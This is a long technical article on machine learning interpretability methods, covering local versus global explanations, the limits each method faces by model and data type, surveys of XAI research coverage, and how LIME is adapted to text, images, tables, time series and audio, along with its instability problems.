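# Why no single interpretability method covers every model and data type, and how local and global explanations trade off

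## What explanation methods do and what limits their reach

In machine learning, an explanation method takes a trained model, and often one input to that model, and produces an account of the model's behaviour that a person can use. People want such accounts mainly because modern models are so large. A person can read a short list of rules, but nobody can trace a prediction by hand through the thousands or billions of learned numbers in a neural network. Researchers have developed many explanation methods, and each works best on some models, some kinds of data or some kinds of question.

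A loan applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to know what in the application led to the refusal, while an auditor examining the bank's model wants to know about all of its decisions, including those on people who have not applied yet. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Managing explanations*, a paper on how financial regulators can deal with opaque AI. They say customers care about the inputs behind a specific output, while developers, validators and regulators care more about how the model functions overall.

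In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them. A letter that says only that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score does not comply. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

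An Austrian mobile operator relied on an automated credit check to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer must be able to understand which personal data was used in the decision and how. Giving the customer the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how much the result would have changed with different data might be.

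Auditors work from guidance such as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), in which US bank supervisors describe sound validation as an assessment of a model's design, assumptions and choice of data. They mention "interpretability measures" as one practical way to carry it out. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, or for the model's predictions near one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the inputs of interest. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, write a local explanation as e(f(x)) and a global one as e(f), where f is the model, x an input and e the explanation method. This notation simplifies slightly, since many local methods have to run f on a set of inputs near x to explain f(x).

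### How post hoc explanations work, and how they go wrong

Some models need no separate explanation method. A bank officer can explain a decision from a small decision tree by reading the branches the application followed. For models too large to read, most methods are post hoc, meaning they run after training and do not change the model.

Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* uses a four-step scheme for post hoc methods that don't use the model's internals: take a sample of data, alter it, collect the model's predictions on the altered data, and aggregate the results. Permutation importance is the simplest example. An analyst measures the model's error on a thousand past loans with known outcomes, then shuffles the income column so that each borrower has someone else's income, and measures the error again. The importance of income is the increase in error.

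Another common method is to fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex one, and then interpret the surrogate instead. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as inferring an approximate, explainable model from the input-output behaviour of the original. The surrogate can imitate the original across all inputs or only in a small neighbourhood of one input, as in the widely used method LIME.

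A post hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, rather than how plausible it looks to people. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the risk of unfaithfulness as a drawback of the post hoc approach itself, because the explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its prediction. Nauta and colleagues want researchers to test faithfulness and plausibility separately, and call them correctness (agreement with the model) and coherence (agreement with what people already believe).

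The CFPB gives an example of an accurate explanation that can seem unreasonable. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for refusing a loan, the lender must disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repayment. "Low income" would sound more reasonable but would be false. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. If a model has learned nonsense from bad data, faithful explanations of it will be nonsensical, and a reader may blame the explanation method. Readers cannot tell whether the model or the method is at fault just by looking at the explanation, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that no measure of an explanation's correctness is universally accepted.

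Even a faithful explanation depends on a comparison that somebody chose. Many methods, including SHAP, produce feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to an output. These contributions are measured against a baseline, the value or distribution that replaces a feature when the method treats it as absent. Traditional credit scorecards also need a baseline, and the CFPB accepts two. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, or with the average among all applicants.

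The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given in an applicant's refusal letter. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If the applicants who barely passed averaged 30 and 15, comparing the applicant with them makes income the main reason, because the applicant is 10 points short on income and 5 on residence. If all applicants averaged 24 and 18, comparing the applicant with that group makes length of residence the main reason, because the applicant is 8 points short on residence and 4 on income. The scorecard and the decision are the same in both cases, and either reason is lawful.

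### Model family, data type and scope

Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis (2020), in *Explainable AI*, classify methods by the models they apply to, the data they handle, and whether they explain a single instance or the whole model. Each of these limits what a method can explain, and they advise practitioners to check all three before choosing one.

Which models a method can explain depends on what it needs from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so in principle it applies to any model. A model-specific method needs an internal part that only some models have. Gini importance, for instance, is designed for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Each tree sorts the training cases through a series of questions (is income above 30,000?), and Gini importance adds up how much the questions about each feature helped to separate the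 classes. It can't be computed for a neural network, which contains no such questions. Sparse autoencoders work on neural networks but not on random forests, because they rewrite a network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a random forest has no such activity.

People accept this restriction partly because model-agnostic methods have drawbacks too. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) lists two drawbacks of working only from inputs and outputs: the methods can be slow when the model is complex or there are many features, and their explanations vary with the sample of inputs the analyst draws.

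Data type, the form of the input, is a less visible limit because a method can run without error on the wrong type and return a useless result. Permutation importance will run on an image classifier, but its score for a single pixel across a collection of photographs is close to meaningless. The pixel in row 40, column 112 shows a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, whereas the income column holds an income for every borrower. Even within one image, Mumuni and Mumuni observe, isolated pixels give a person no relevant clue to the decision. The usual solution, which Molnar mentions, is to explain patches of the image instead of pixels. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, also depend on a viewer who can recognise what lies under the colour, and few people can do that with a raw sensor reading.

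An explanation's scope limits who can use it. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. This counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. It may be exactly what the applicant needs, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether debt matters much for anyone else. A chart of the average prediction at each level of debt shows the overall pattern, but the applicant may be nothing like the average. Regional explanations fall between the two because they hold within a stated part of the input space, such as first-time borrowers. Molnar notes that an analyst can produce one by applying a global method to a subset of the data.

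A method that avoids one limit can still have others. In the classification by Carrillo and colleagues, LIME and SHAP work on any model but explain only individual predictions. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input number, so they can be used on almost any data that a neural network accepts. Linardatos and colleagues report that the developers of DeepLIFT, a closely related method that traces differences from a reference input through the network, demonstrated it on models of both natural images and genomics data. But gradient methods cannot usefully explain a random forest trained on the same genomics data, because the forest's output is flat between the thresholds in its trees and jumps at them, so the gradient is either zero or undefined.

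| Method | Models | Data | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | Tree-based models | Tables | Global |
| Permutation importance | Any | Data whose columns keep one meaning | Global |
| LIME | Any | Any, once someone has chosen the pieces to vary | Local |
| Integrated gradients (a gradient method) | Neural networks | Any that the network takes in as numbers | Local |

### The switch model

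With a real model nobody knows the right explanation in advance, which makes it hard to catch a method in an error. A very small artificial model avoids the problem. The switch model has three yes/no inputs, A, B and G, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each is 1 with probability one half, independently of the other two. The output is 10 times A when G is 0, and 10 times B when G is 1. As a formula:

f(A, B, G) = 10 × [(1 − G) × A + G × B]

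| | A=0, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=1, B=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G=0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| G=1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All eight inputs are equally likely and four of them give 10, so the average output is 5.

For the input A=1, B=0, G=0, a correct local explanation is that the output is 10 because G is 0 and A is 1, regardless of B. A correct global explanation is that A determines the output when G is 0, and B determines it when G is 1.

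Successful imitation is weak evidence of faithfulness, even in this toy example. A surrogate with the rule "ten times A" gives the right output on six of the eight inputs, but someone who read it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that B and G play no part.

### Why a case may have no method

A search may find no method for some combination of model family, data type and scope. Such a gap can have three quite different causes, and its existence alone does not show which one applies.

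A model may lack an explanation method because nobody has built one yet. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore's observation that established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI are generally lacking. That could be because the area is young and the work is unfinished. Convincing evidence for this cause comes only later, when someone extends a known method to the new case and the extension passes tests of faithfulness.

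A method's design can also rule out certain models. No amount of further work will make Gini importance apply to neural networks, or gradient methods apply to random forests. An engineer can work around this, for example by training a neural network to imitate the forest and then taking the network's gradients. But those gradients describe the imitation, so the explanation is wrong wherever the network departs from the forest. The workaround may still be worthwhile if someone measures how closely the network matches the forest.

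The remaining possibility is that no method could succeed, which can be proved for a case as small as the switch model. Suppose an auditor wants a global explanation that assigns one fixed contribution to each value of each input, with contributions that add up to the exact output on all eight inputs. Hold B at 0. When G is 0, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 10. When G is 1, the same change has no effect. The difference between the fixed contributions of A's two values would have to be both 10 and 0, so no such explanation exists. The proof only rules out meeting both demands together. An auditor who gives up fixed contributions can still have an exact global explanation, which is a one-sentence statement of how G selects between A and B.

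## Which models and data the research has studied

Gaps in coverage that exist only because nobody has built a method yet are most likely to be found where few researchers have worked. Several groups have counted papers by the model they explain, the data that model takes and the scope of the explanation. Neural networks were the most studied type of model in every count that included model type. The most studied data type depended heavily on where the group searched for papers.

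### Twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020

Nauta and colleagues made the broadest of these counts. They searched twelve large conferences on AI, computer vision, language, data mining and web search for papers with a form of "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 606 from 2014 to 2020. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and off-topic papers, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced an explanation method.

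Of the 312 papers, 75% (about 234) explain neural networks. Only 15% (about 47) present a method that its authors say works on any predictive model. Another 17% fall under "other", usually a model that the paper itself introduces. A paper can count in several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Nauta and colleagues recorded what each paper's authors claimed, so these figures do not show that 15% of methods work on every kind of model. Authors can claim this for a method that needs only inputs and outputs, even if no one has tried it on more than two or three models. Model-agnostic methods also work on neural networks, so the share of methods usable on neural networks is probably above 75%. Few papers set out to explain another particular family of models, such as tree ensembles or support vector machines.

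The imbalance in scope is nearly as large, with 64% of the papers explaining single predictions and 30% inspecting some global property of the model, such as which features matter most overall. Nauta and colleagues suggest that people may care more about specific decisions, or that global methods may be harder to develop. These percentages can't distinguish between the two reasons, but the review also covered 49 papers that only applied or evaluated existing methods, and 82% of those dealt with single predictions. Those papers didn't involve developing a method, so the difficulty of development is unlikely to be the only reason, although a shortage of global methods would also leave fewer of them to apply.

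Few of the 312 papers fit a surrogate to the whole model. Nauta and colleagues suspect that researchers avoid this because a surrogate may produce the same outputs as the model but compute them differently. For example, the rule "ten times A" did this on most inputs of the switch model.

The papers most often explain models that use images, text or tables. Most heatmaps are for image models, and most explanations written in words are for text models. Feature importance scores appear with every data type, including data that fit none of the reviewers' categories, and Nauta and colleagues consider them the most generally applicable form of explanation. However, such scores are easy to produce for almost anything, so their wide use does not mean that they are equally meaningful for every data type.

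Linardatos and colleagues, who surveyed methods at the end of the same period, called tables and images the most common data types and added that there were "also some methods for text data". They found that much of the attention in Python software went to deep learning for images, especially to saliency maps, a kind of heatmap. There was so much work on deep learning that they gave it its own category and grouped all other opaque models in a second. They report that an earlier survey by Arrieta and colleagues also classified deep learning separately because there were so many methods.

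The conference count relies on a search of titles, so it misses relevant papers whose titles lack the search terms, and the effect on its results is hard to estimate. For example, DeepLIFT appeared in 2017 at one of the twelve conferences, but the search would not have returned it because its title, *Learning important features through propagating activation differences*, contains no form of "explain" or "interpret". The count is also old. It includes only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, so it is best read as a historical baseline that mainly describes the years 2016 to 2020, before large language models came into general use.

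### Counts from particular fields

More recent counts cover narrower areas, and some rank the data types differently. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and kept 82 healthcare studies in which participants, usually with medical training, assessed explanations of a real model's predictions.

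Tables were the most studied data type (35 studies), followed by images (27), time series (12), video (8), graphs (7), text (4) and audio (1). Text ranks second to last here, although it is one of the three leading types at the computer science conferences. The count for time series overstates how much they were studied separately from tables. Eight of the twelve studies count as both because they use raw health records, in which the same measurements recur over a patient's stay, so only four use time series without a table.

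The mix of models also differs. Neural networks were still the most common, but they appeared in fewer than half of the studies (37 of 82), compared with 16 for tree-based models and 9 for linear ones. SHAP was the most common explanation method, used in 17 studies, compared with 7 for Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks.

Tabular data is even more prominent in a newer review of a single medical specialty, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026), which collected 121 studies with a search that ran to February 2026. The main data source was the structured part of electronic health records in 51 studies, clinical notes in 23, administrative or insurance claims data in 12, and wearable sensors in 4. The review has no category for images. About half of the studies, 61, used an explanation method or a model simple enough to read directly, most often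 with feature importance rankings or SHAP values. The data counts also include the 60 studies that did neither, so they are better evidence of which data the field's models use than of which data its explanations cover.

Cancer imaging studies all use scans, so the field itself determines the data type. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, more than half of them in 2024. Deep learning was the main approach in 70.1% of the studies, close to the conference figure for neural networks. Post hoc explanation alone was used in 305 studies (82.2%), of which 53.4% used visualisations such as heatmaps and 36.4% used feature relevance scores.

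Even here, the boundary between image and table studies is unclear. Another 18.1% of the studies used classical machine learning, mostly on radiomics, which are measurements such as the size, shape and texture of a tumour that software computes from the scan. In a radiomics study, the classifier receives a row of these measurements instead of the image, and SHAP or a feature ranking explains its predictions as it would for any other tabular data. Whether a reviewer calls this an image study or a table study depends on whether they sort by what the doctor looks at or what the model takes in.

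*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 papers from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining models that use attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs each piece of the input against the others. Most of the models combined several types of data or generated sequences. Language was the most common data type, followed by vision, and programming code was the least common. This order is partly a result of the reviewers' decision to include models that turn text into more text, such as translation systems, which need no second data type. The reviewers also counted time series as tables, so their count cannot show how common each is separately.

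*A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* is limited to one model family, one data type and one task. Even within that narrow scope, it sorts 130 papers on convolutional neural networks, the type of network most closely associated with images.

| Review | What the reviewers counted | Leading data | Choice that shapes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, 2014–2020 | Images, text, tables | Conferences include two on vision and one on language |
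| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 healthcare user studies, to May 2024 | Tables, then images | People had to assess the explanations |
| Zaidi and colleagues | 121 palliative care studies, to February 2026 | Structured health records | Studies did not have to explain their models |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 cancer imaging studies, 2017–2024 | Scans | Images only |
| Kibria and colleagues | 55 papers, January 2020 to January 2024 | Language, then vision | Attention-based models only |

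None of the newer reviews repeats the conference count across the whole field, so they cannot show whether the 75% for neural networks has since gone up or down. Nauta and colleagues counted papers that introduce methods, while the medical reviews mostly count studies that use them. SHAP, for example, adds one paper to the first kind of count but 17 studies to the healthcare count. This difference may explain part of the disagreement over tables. If a general method already works well enough on tables for most users, researchers have less reason to publish new methods for them, and tables will look neglected in a count of new methods even if they are the most common data type in studies that apply existing ones.

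It is harder to say whether research on the internals of networks favours one type of data. The most common techniques in the review by Kibria and colleagues are based on attention, which is internal to the network, and language is the most common data type there. But every paper in that review had to involve an attention-based model, and attention was originally a technique for machine translation, so a lead for language was almost guaranteed. Older work on internals often concerned images. For example, Linardatos and colleagues describe deconvolution, which traces activity in the middle layers of an image network back to the pixels that caused it. It is plausible that current work favours language models, but these counts do not measure that.

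### Possible reasons for the tilt

The best-supported reason is that explanation research follows the models people find both useful and hard to understand. Nauta and colleagues suggest this reason for the 75% figure, pointing to neural networks' opacity and leading performance. Linardatos and colleagues date deep learning's dominance on accuracy benchmarks to around 2012, and image recognition was among its earliest successes.

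If this reason is right, neural networks should make up a smaller share of the explanation literature in fields where other models remain common, and they do. They account for 45% of the healthcare user studies, where tables are the most common data type and tree-based models are still in regular use, while deep learning accounts for 70% of the cancer imaging studies. Attention also fits the pattern, since it began with text and text is the most common data type in the review of attention-based models. This evidence is a correlation across a handful of reviews that used different rules, but the other explanations have less support.

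The choice of venues certainly affects the counts. Two of the twelve conferences, CVPR and ICCV, are devoted to computer vision and one, ACL, to language, while none is devoted to medicine or to signals such as sensor readings. Nauta and colleagues warn that their choice of venues may have strongly influenced their figures on the tasks that models perform, and the same must be true of data types. In the review by Kibria and colleagues, the most common venue was EMNLP, another language conference, and language was the most common data type. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues included a medical database in their search, and tables were the most common data type in their review. Prestigious vision and language conferences may well also draw researchers away from other data, but these reviews contain no test of this.

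Shared datasets may partly explain which data researchers have studied, though the evidence is incomplete. In cancer imaging, 149 of the 371 studies used only open data and another 100 combined open with private data, so about two thirds depended at least partly on public collections. Kibria and colleagues point out that large image collections such as MS COCO and PASCAL VOC also come with annotations of what each picture contains. If a dog is already outlined in an image, for example, a researcher can check whether a heatmap falls on it without having the image labeled again.

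Image researchers use public data and benefit from it, but this does not show that they chose images for that reason. Research in palliative care suggests that convenient data can also lead researchers to work with data other than images. Of the 121 studies there, 92 looked back at existing patient cohorts, which Zaidi and colleagues attribute to the use of existing clinical databases and health records. The data available to those researchers was mostly in tables.

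Another common idea is that images attract researchers because anyone can judge a picture by eye. Informal judgement was widespread. A third of the 312 conference papers supported their method only with examples that looked convincing. Of the 193 cancer imaging studies that reported some validation of their explanations, 104 relied on experts or users and 10 relied on quantitative metrics.

However, this habit would explain the tilt toward images only if image papers relied on examples more than papers on other data do. Nauta and colleagues break the figure down by year and by conference, but neither breakdown separates images from tables or text. About half of the papers at the more application-oriented conferences offered only examples, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones. People can also judge some explanations of other data quickly. A doctor, for example, can look at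 a ranking of named risk factors and say whether it makes sense. The idea therefore remains conjecture as an explanation for why images lead tables. It is more convincing as a reason why raw sensor signals, which few people can read by eye, get little attention.

### Paper counts and performance

A data type may have few papers because researchers neglected it, because they tried existing methods and found them adequate, or because they tried and failed without publishing the failures. The 12 healthcare studies with time series, the 7 with graphs and the single study with audio do not indicate which of these explanations applies.

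A large number of studies is also weak evidence of success. Of 371 cancer imaging studies with explanations, 178 report no validation of those explanations, so researchers can produce heatmaps for years without learning how many are faithful.

To test whether a method works on a data type, researchers need to know the right explanation in advance, as they do with the switch model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes such tests for simple black-and-white images, time series and tables. On time series, it compared methods including LIME, RISE and two versions of SHAP. RISE hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes. LIME performed competitively, which suggests that a simple model fitted around one input can recover at least part of a pattern over time.

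## How LIME is rebuilt for each type of data

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) originally proposed LIME for text and images, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists it as usable on any type of data. But LIME works by removing parts of the input, so for each type of data someone has to decide what the parts are and what replaces a removed one.

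### The algorithm

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a surrogate to the model's output on altered copies of the input. For a film review that a model has scored as positive, it works as follows:

1. Divide the input into pieces that LIME can switch on or off, here the words.
2. Make several thousand copies of the review, each with some words switched off at random.
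3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a sample weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are on, allowing only a few words to have a non-zero coefficient. Those coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that makes this sum as small as possible:

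ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the input and f(z) is the model's score for an altered copy z. The string z′ has a 1 for each piece that is on in the copy and a 0 for each that is off, and g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction from that string. G is the family of allowed surrogates, usually linear models. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the sample weight π(z) falls as D grows. L is the total weighted squared error. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate in G that minimizes L + Ω(g).

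LIME picks K pieces with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, because checking every possible set of K pieces would take too long. It then refits the coefficients of those K pieces.

LIME uses only the model's output, f(z), so it can explain any model that returns a number. In 2016, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for a large image network. The type of data matters when LIME turns z′, a string of ones and zeros, into z, an actual text, picture or table row.

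LIME can work well when the pieces suit the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained review classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find, and it found more than 90% of them on average. They also built a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

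Snow is easy to find this way because it lies in particular patches of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint is in every patch and no pattern of missing patches can represent it.

### What "off" means

For text, LIME deletes a word or replaces it with a placeholder. Readers can easily understand an explanation based on words, but the altered text is often something nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A model trained on ordinary sentences may react to broken ones in ways that have little to do with the original review.

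**Images.** A segmentation algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. LIME then switches a patch off by replacing it with a baseline, which can be grey, black, the patch's average colour or a blurred copy of the patch. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, note that a black baseline can make LIME miss important black pixels, since switching them off changes nothing.

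**Tables.** A column such as income has no natural "off" state. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the standard software cuts each numerical column into four ranges that hold equal numbers of training cases. To make a copy, it picks one of the four ranges at random for each column and draws a value from it. A column counts as "on" if its new value falls in the same range as the original, and "off" otherwise. The explanation therefore refers to ranges, as in "income between 30,000 and 45,000 raised the score".

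The software draws each column separately, so it can produce a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years with one employer. It also produces few copies close to the original. With ten columns, the chance that every value stays in its original range is one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, LIME ignores columns the model does not use, and that for a linear model its coefficients are proportional to the model's own. They also showed that the explanation depends only on which ranges the input falls into, so a small pay rise that crosses a boundary can change it completely. For decision trees, the ranges can produce misleading artefacts. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of LIME, attributes the loss of any obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the model's gradient to this division into ranges.

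**Time series.** A single reading is usually as uninformative as a single pixel, so most versions replace whole segments of the series. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel et al., 2021) offers five ways to divide a series into segments and three ways to replace a segment. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023), which deals with monitoring the condition of machines, tries two ways to divide the series and five replacements. One division uses windows of equal length, and the other places the boundaries so that readings within a segment stay close to their average.

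Realistic samples are harder to generate for time series than for tables, because each value depends on the ones before it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) warns that adding random noise can create sequences that are impossible given what came earlier. It also asks whether "local" should mean points close together in time or points with similar recent histories, since the two can give quite different neighbourhoods.

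**Other data.** *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of LIME for several less common data types. One audio version separates a recording into sources such as piano, vocals and drums, so a listener can hear the part that mattered. A version for graphs uses the nodes as pieces. A version for models that answer questions about pictures explains the image and the text separately, and then how the two interact.

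| Data | Pieces | "Off" | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words | Deleted or replaced by a placeholder | Broken sentences |
| Images | Superpixels | Painted over or blurred | Flat shapes that occur in no photograph |
| Tables | Columns cut into ranges | Value drawn from another range | Impossible combinations |
| Time series | Segments | Replaced, for example by noise | Sequences that could not occur |
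| Audio | Instruments and voices, or slices of time and pitch | Left out of the recording | Imperfect separation of the sources |

Knab and colleagues classify 48 adaptations of LIME. Of these, 21 are only for tables, 6 for images, 6 for time series, 2 for text, 2 for audio, 1 for graphs and 1 for images combined with text. The other 9 are meant for text, tables and images. Tables lead by a wide margin, unlike in the conference counts, so at least for LIME, researchers have neglected audio and graphs rather than tables.

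### How the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation

Even with well-chosen pieces, the explanation depends on which altered copies count as close to the original. Suppose a sentiment model, where a score of 1 is entirely positive, gives "not good" 0.1, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.3, and 0.5 when both words are missing. LIME has to explain the 0.1 with one coefficient for each word.

| Words present | Model's score | Surrogate fitted to all four cases equally | Surrogate fitted without the "neither" case |
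|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Coefficient of "good"** | | **+0.1** | **−0.2** |

Adding "good" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.2 when "not" is present. If all four cases count equally, "good" gets a coefficient of +0.1, the average of these two effects. If the case with neither word gets no weight, the surrogate fits the other three exactly and the coefficient is −0.2, the effect of "good" when "not" is present. If each missing word halves a copy's sample weight, the coefficient is zero and "good" appears not to matter.

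Both fits are correct calculations. A reader who wants to know the effect of "good" in this phrase needs the −0.2, but LIME outputs a single number without showing which neighbourhood produced it.

Adding a term for the pair of words would fit all four cases exactly, whatever their sample weights. The surrogate would start at 0.5, add 0.4 for "good", subtract 0.2 for "not", and subtract another 0.6 if both are present. Some adaptations that Knab and colleagues describe allow curved surrogates or return a rule such as "not good means negative". Adding pair terms makes the explanation longer, since a text of 20 words has 190 pairs.

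The switch model shows the same effect in a case where the right answer is known. For the input A=1, B=0, G=0, B is irrelevant. Let "off" mean the opposite value. If all eight inputs count equally, LIME gives A a coefficient of +5, B −5 and G zero, so it misses the switch and gives weight to the irrelevant B. If only the copies with at most one change count, A and G each get +10 and B gets zero, which is correct. A narrow neighbourhood is better here, but it causes other problems when LIME has to estimate the coefficients from random samples.

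### Kernel width and random sampling

The kernel width σ controls how far the neighbourhood extends, and there is no generally accepted way to set it. LIME for tabular data uses 0.75 "with no further explanation", as Gaudel et al. (2022) remark in *s-LIME*. When they lowered it to 0.1 in their example, every coefficient became zero. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing the kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation. In a simulation with a known pattern, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that narrower kernels recovered the pattern more clearly, but with a real model there is no known pattern to check against.

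*OptiLIME* (2020) reports that, on a small artificial dataset, widening the kernel made explanations more stable from run to run but made the linear surrogate fit less well. The worse fit is expected, because any smooth function is nearly straight over a small enough region. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability and fit.

On images, a narrow kernel harms both stability and fit. Tan and colleagues tested LIME on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At the default width for images, 0.25, the surrogate accounted for almost none of the variation in the model's output. Even with more than 2,000 altered copies of each photograph, two runs with different seeds typically agreed on about 11 of the 20 most important patches (an average overlap of about 0.4, measured as patches on both lists divided by patches on either).

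This happens because few of the copies are close to the original image. LIME switches each patch on or off with equal probability, so in an image with 20 patches only about one copy in 50,000 has at most one patch missing. The sample weight is about 10⁻⁷ for a copy missing one patch and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for a copy missing half of them. The image software includes a small penalty on large coefficients. When the sample weights are this small, the penalty outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero, so the ranking of patches is random.

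Tan and colleagues solve this by drawing copies that are already close to the original. One version draws each copy with a probability proportional to the weight LIME would give it, then counts all copies equally. With unlimited samples, this gives the same explanation as LIME. Another version adds random noise to the picture instead of removing patches. Both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

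Stability alone is weak evidence for the first version. By its formula, a given patch is missing about once in nine million draws at the default width, so a few hundred copies would nearly all be the untouched photograph. Runs can agree perfectly even when none of them contains any information about the patches. Ten participants preferred the new explanations, rating them 3.42 out of 5 against LIME's 2.33 for pictures that the model got wrong, but such ratings measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

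*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) identifies the same shortage and proposes spreading samples more evenly across masking levels. It also points out that the damage depends on the image. LIME gets varied scores if the model can still recognise something in a half-masked image. Otherwise, almost every copy gets the same uninformative score.

LIME's explanations are also unstable on tabular data. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 columns, using 1,000 altered copies each time. Only three features appeared in the top five every time. S-LIME adds copies until a statistical test indicates that the next feature selected would still rank ahead of the runner-up in a fresh sample. Over 20 runs, this raised the average overlap of the top five features from 0.59 to 0.85.

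The problem was worse for a network that predicted sepsis from hospital records. LIME treated 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements as 600 unrelated columns. For two patients, the top-five overlap was 0.26 and 0.18, so two runs typically shared only one or two of their five main features. S-LIME raised these figures to 1.0 and 0.78, but it could use up to 100,000 copies instead of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues caution that a linear model with a few features may not suit such a network, and call the use of altered inputs on time series an open problem. If a linear model is unsuitable, using more samples makes LIME's explanations more consistent but doesn't correct that mismatch.

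Other repairs rely less on random copies, or avoid them entirely. DLIME uses real training cases near the input, so repeated runs agree. But it needs access to the training data, and Zhou and colleagues note that there may be few cases nearby. BayLIME can combine the samples with prior knowledge about which features matter, which makes the result steadier but dependent on that prior. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME.

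It is also hard to tell which fix to LIME works best, because many papers compared their new version only with the original, and Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the methods they surveyed.

### Choosing the patches in an image

The choice of segmentation algorithm can matter as much as the sampling. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) tested several algorithms on 85 blood-smear images that a network had correctly classified as infected with malaria. It compared LIME's most important patch with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. The overlap was 0.52 with LIME's default algorithm, Quickshift, 0.89 with a tuned version of Quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. However, the study had tuned the alternatives to maximise this overlap. The person's marking also shows which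 area the network should use, which may not be the area it does use.

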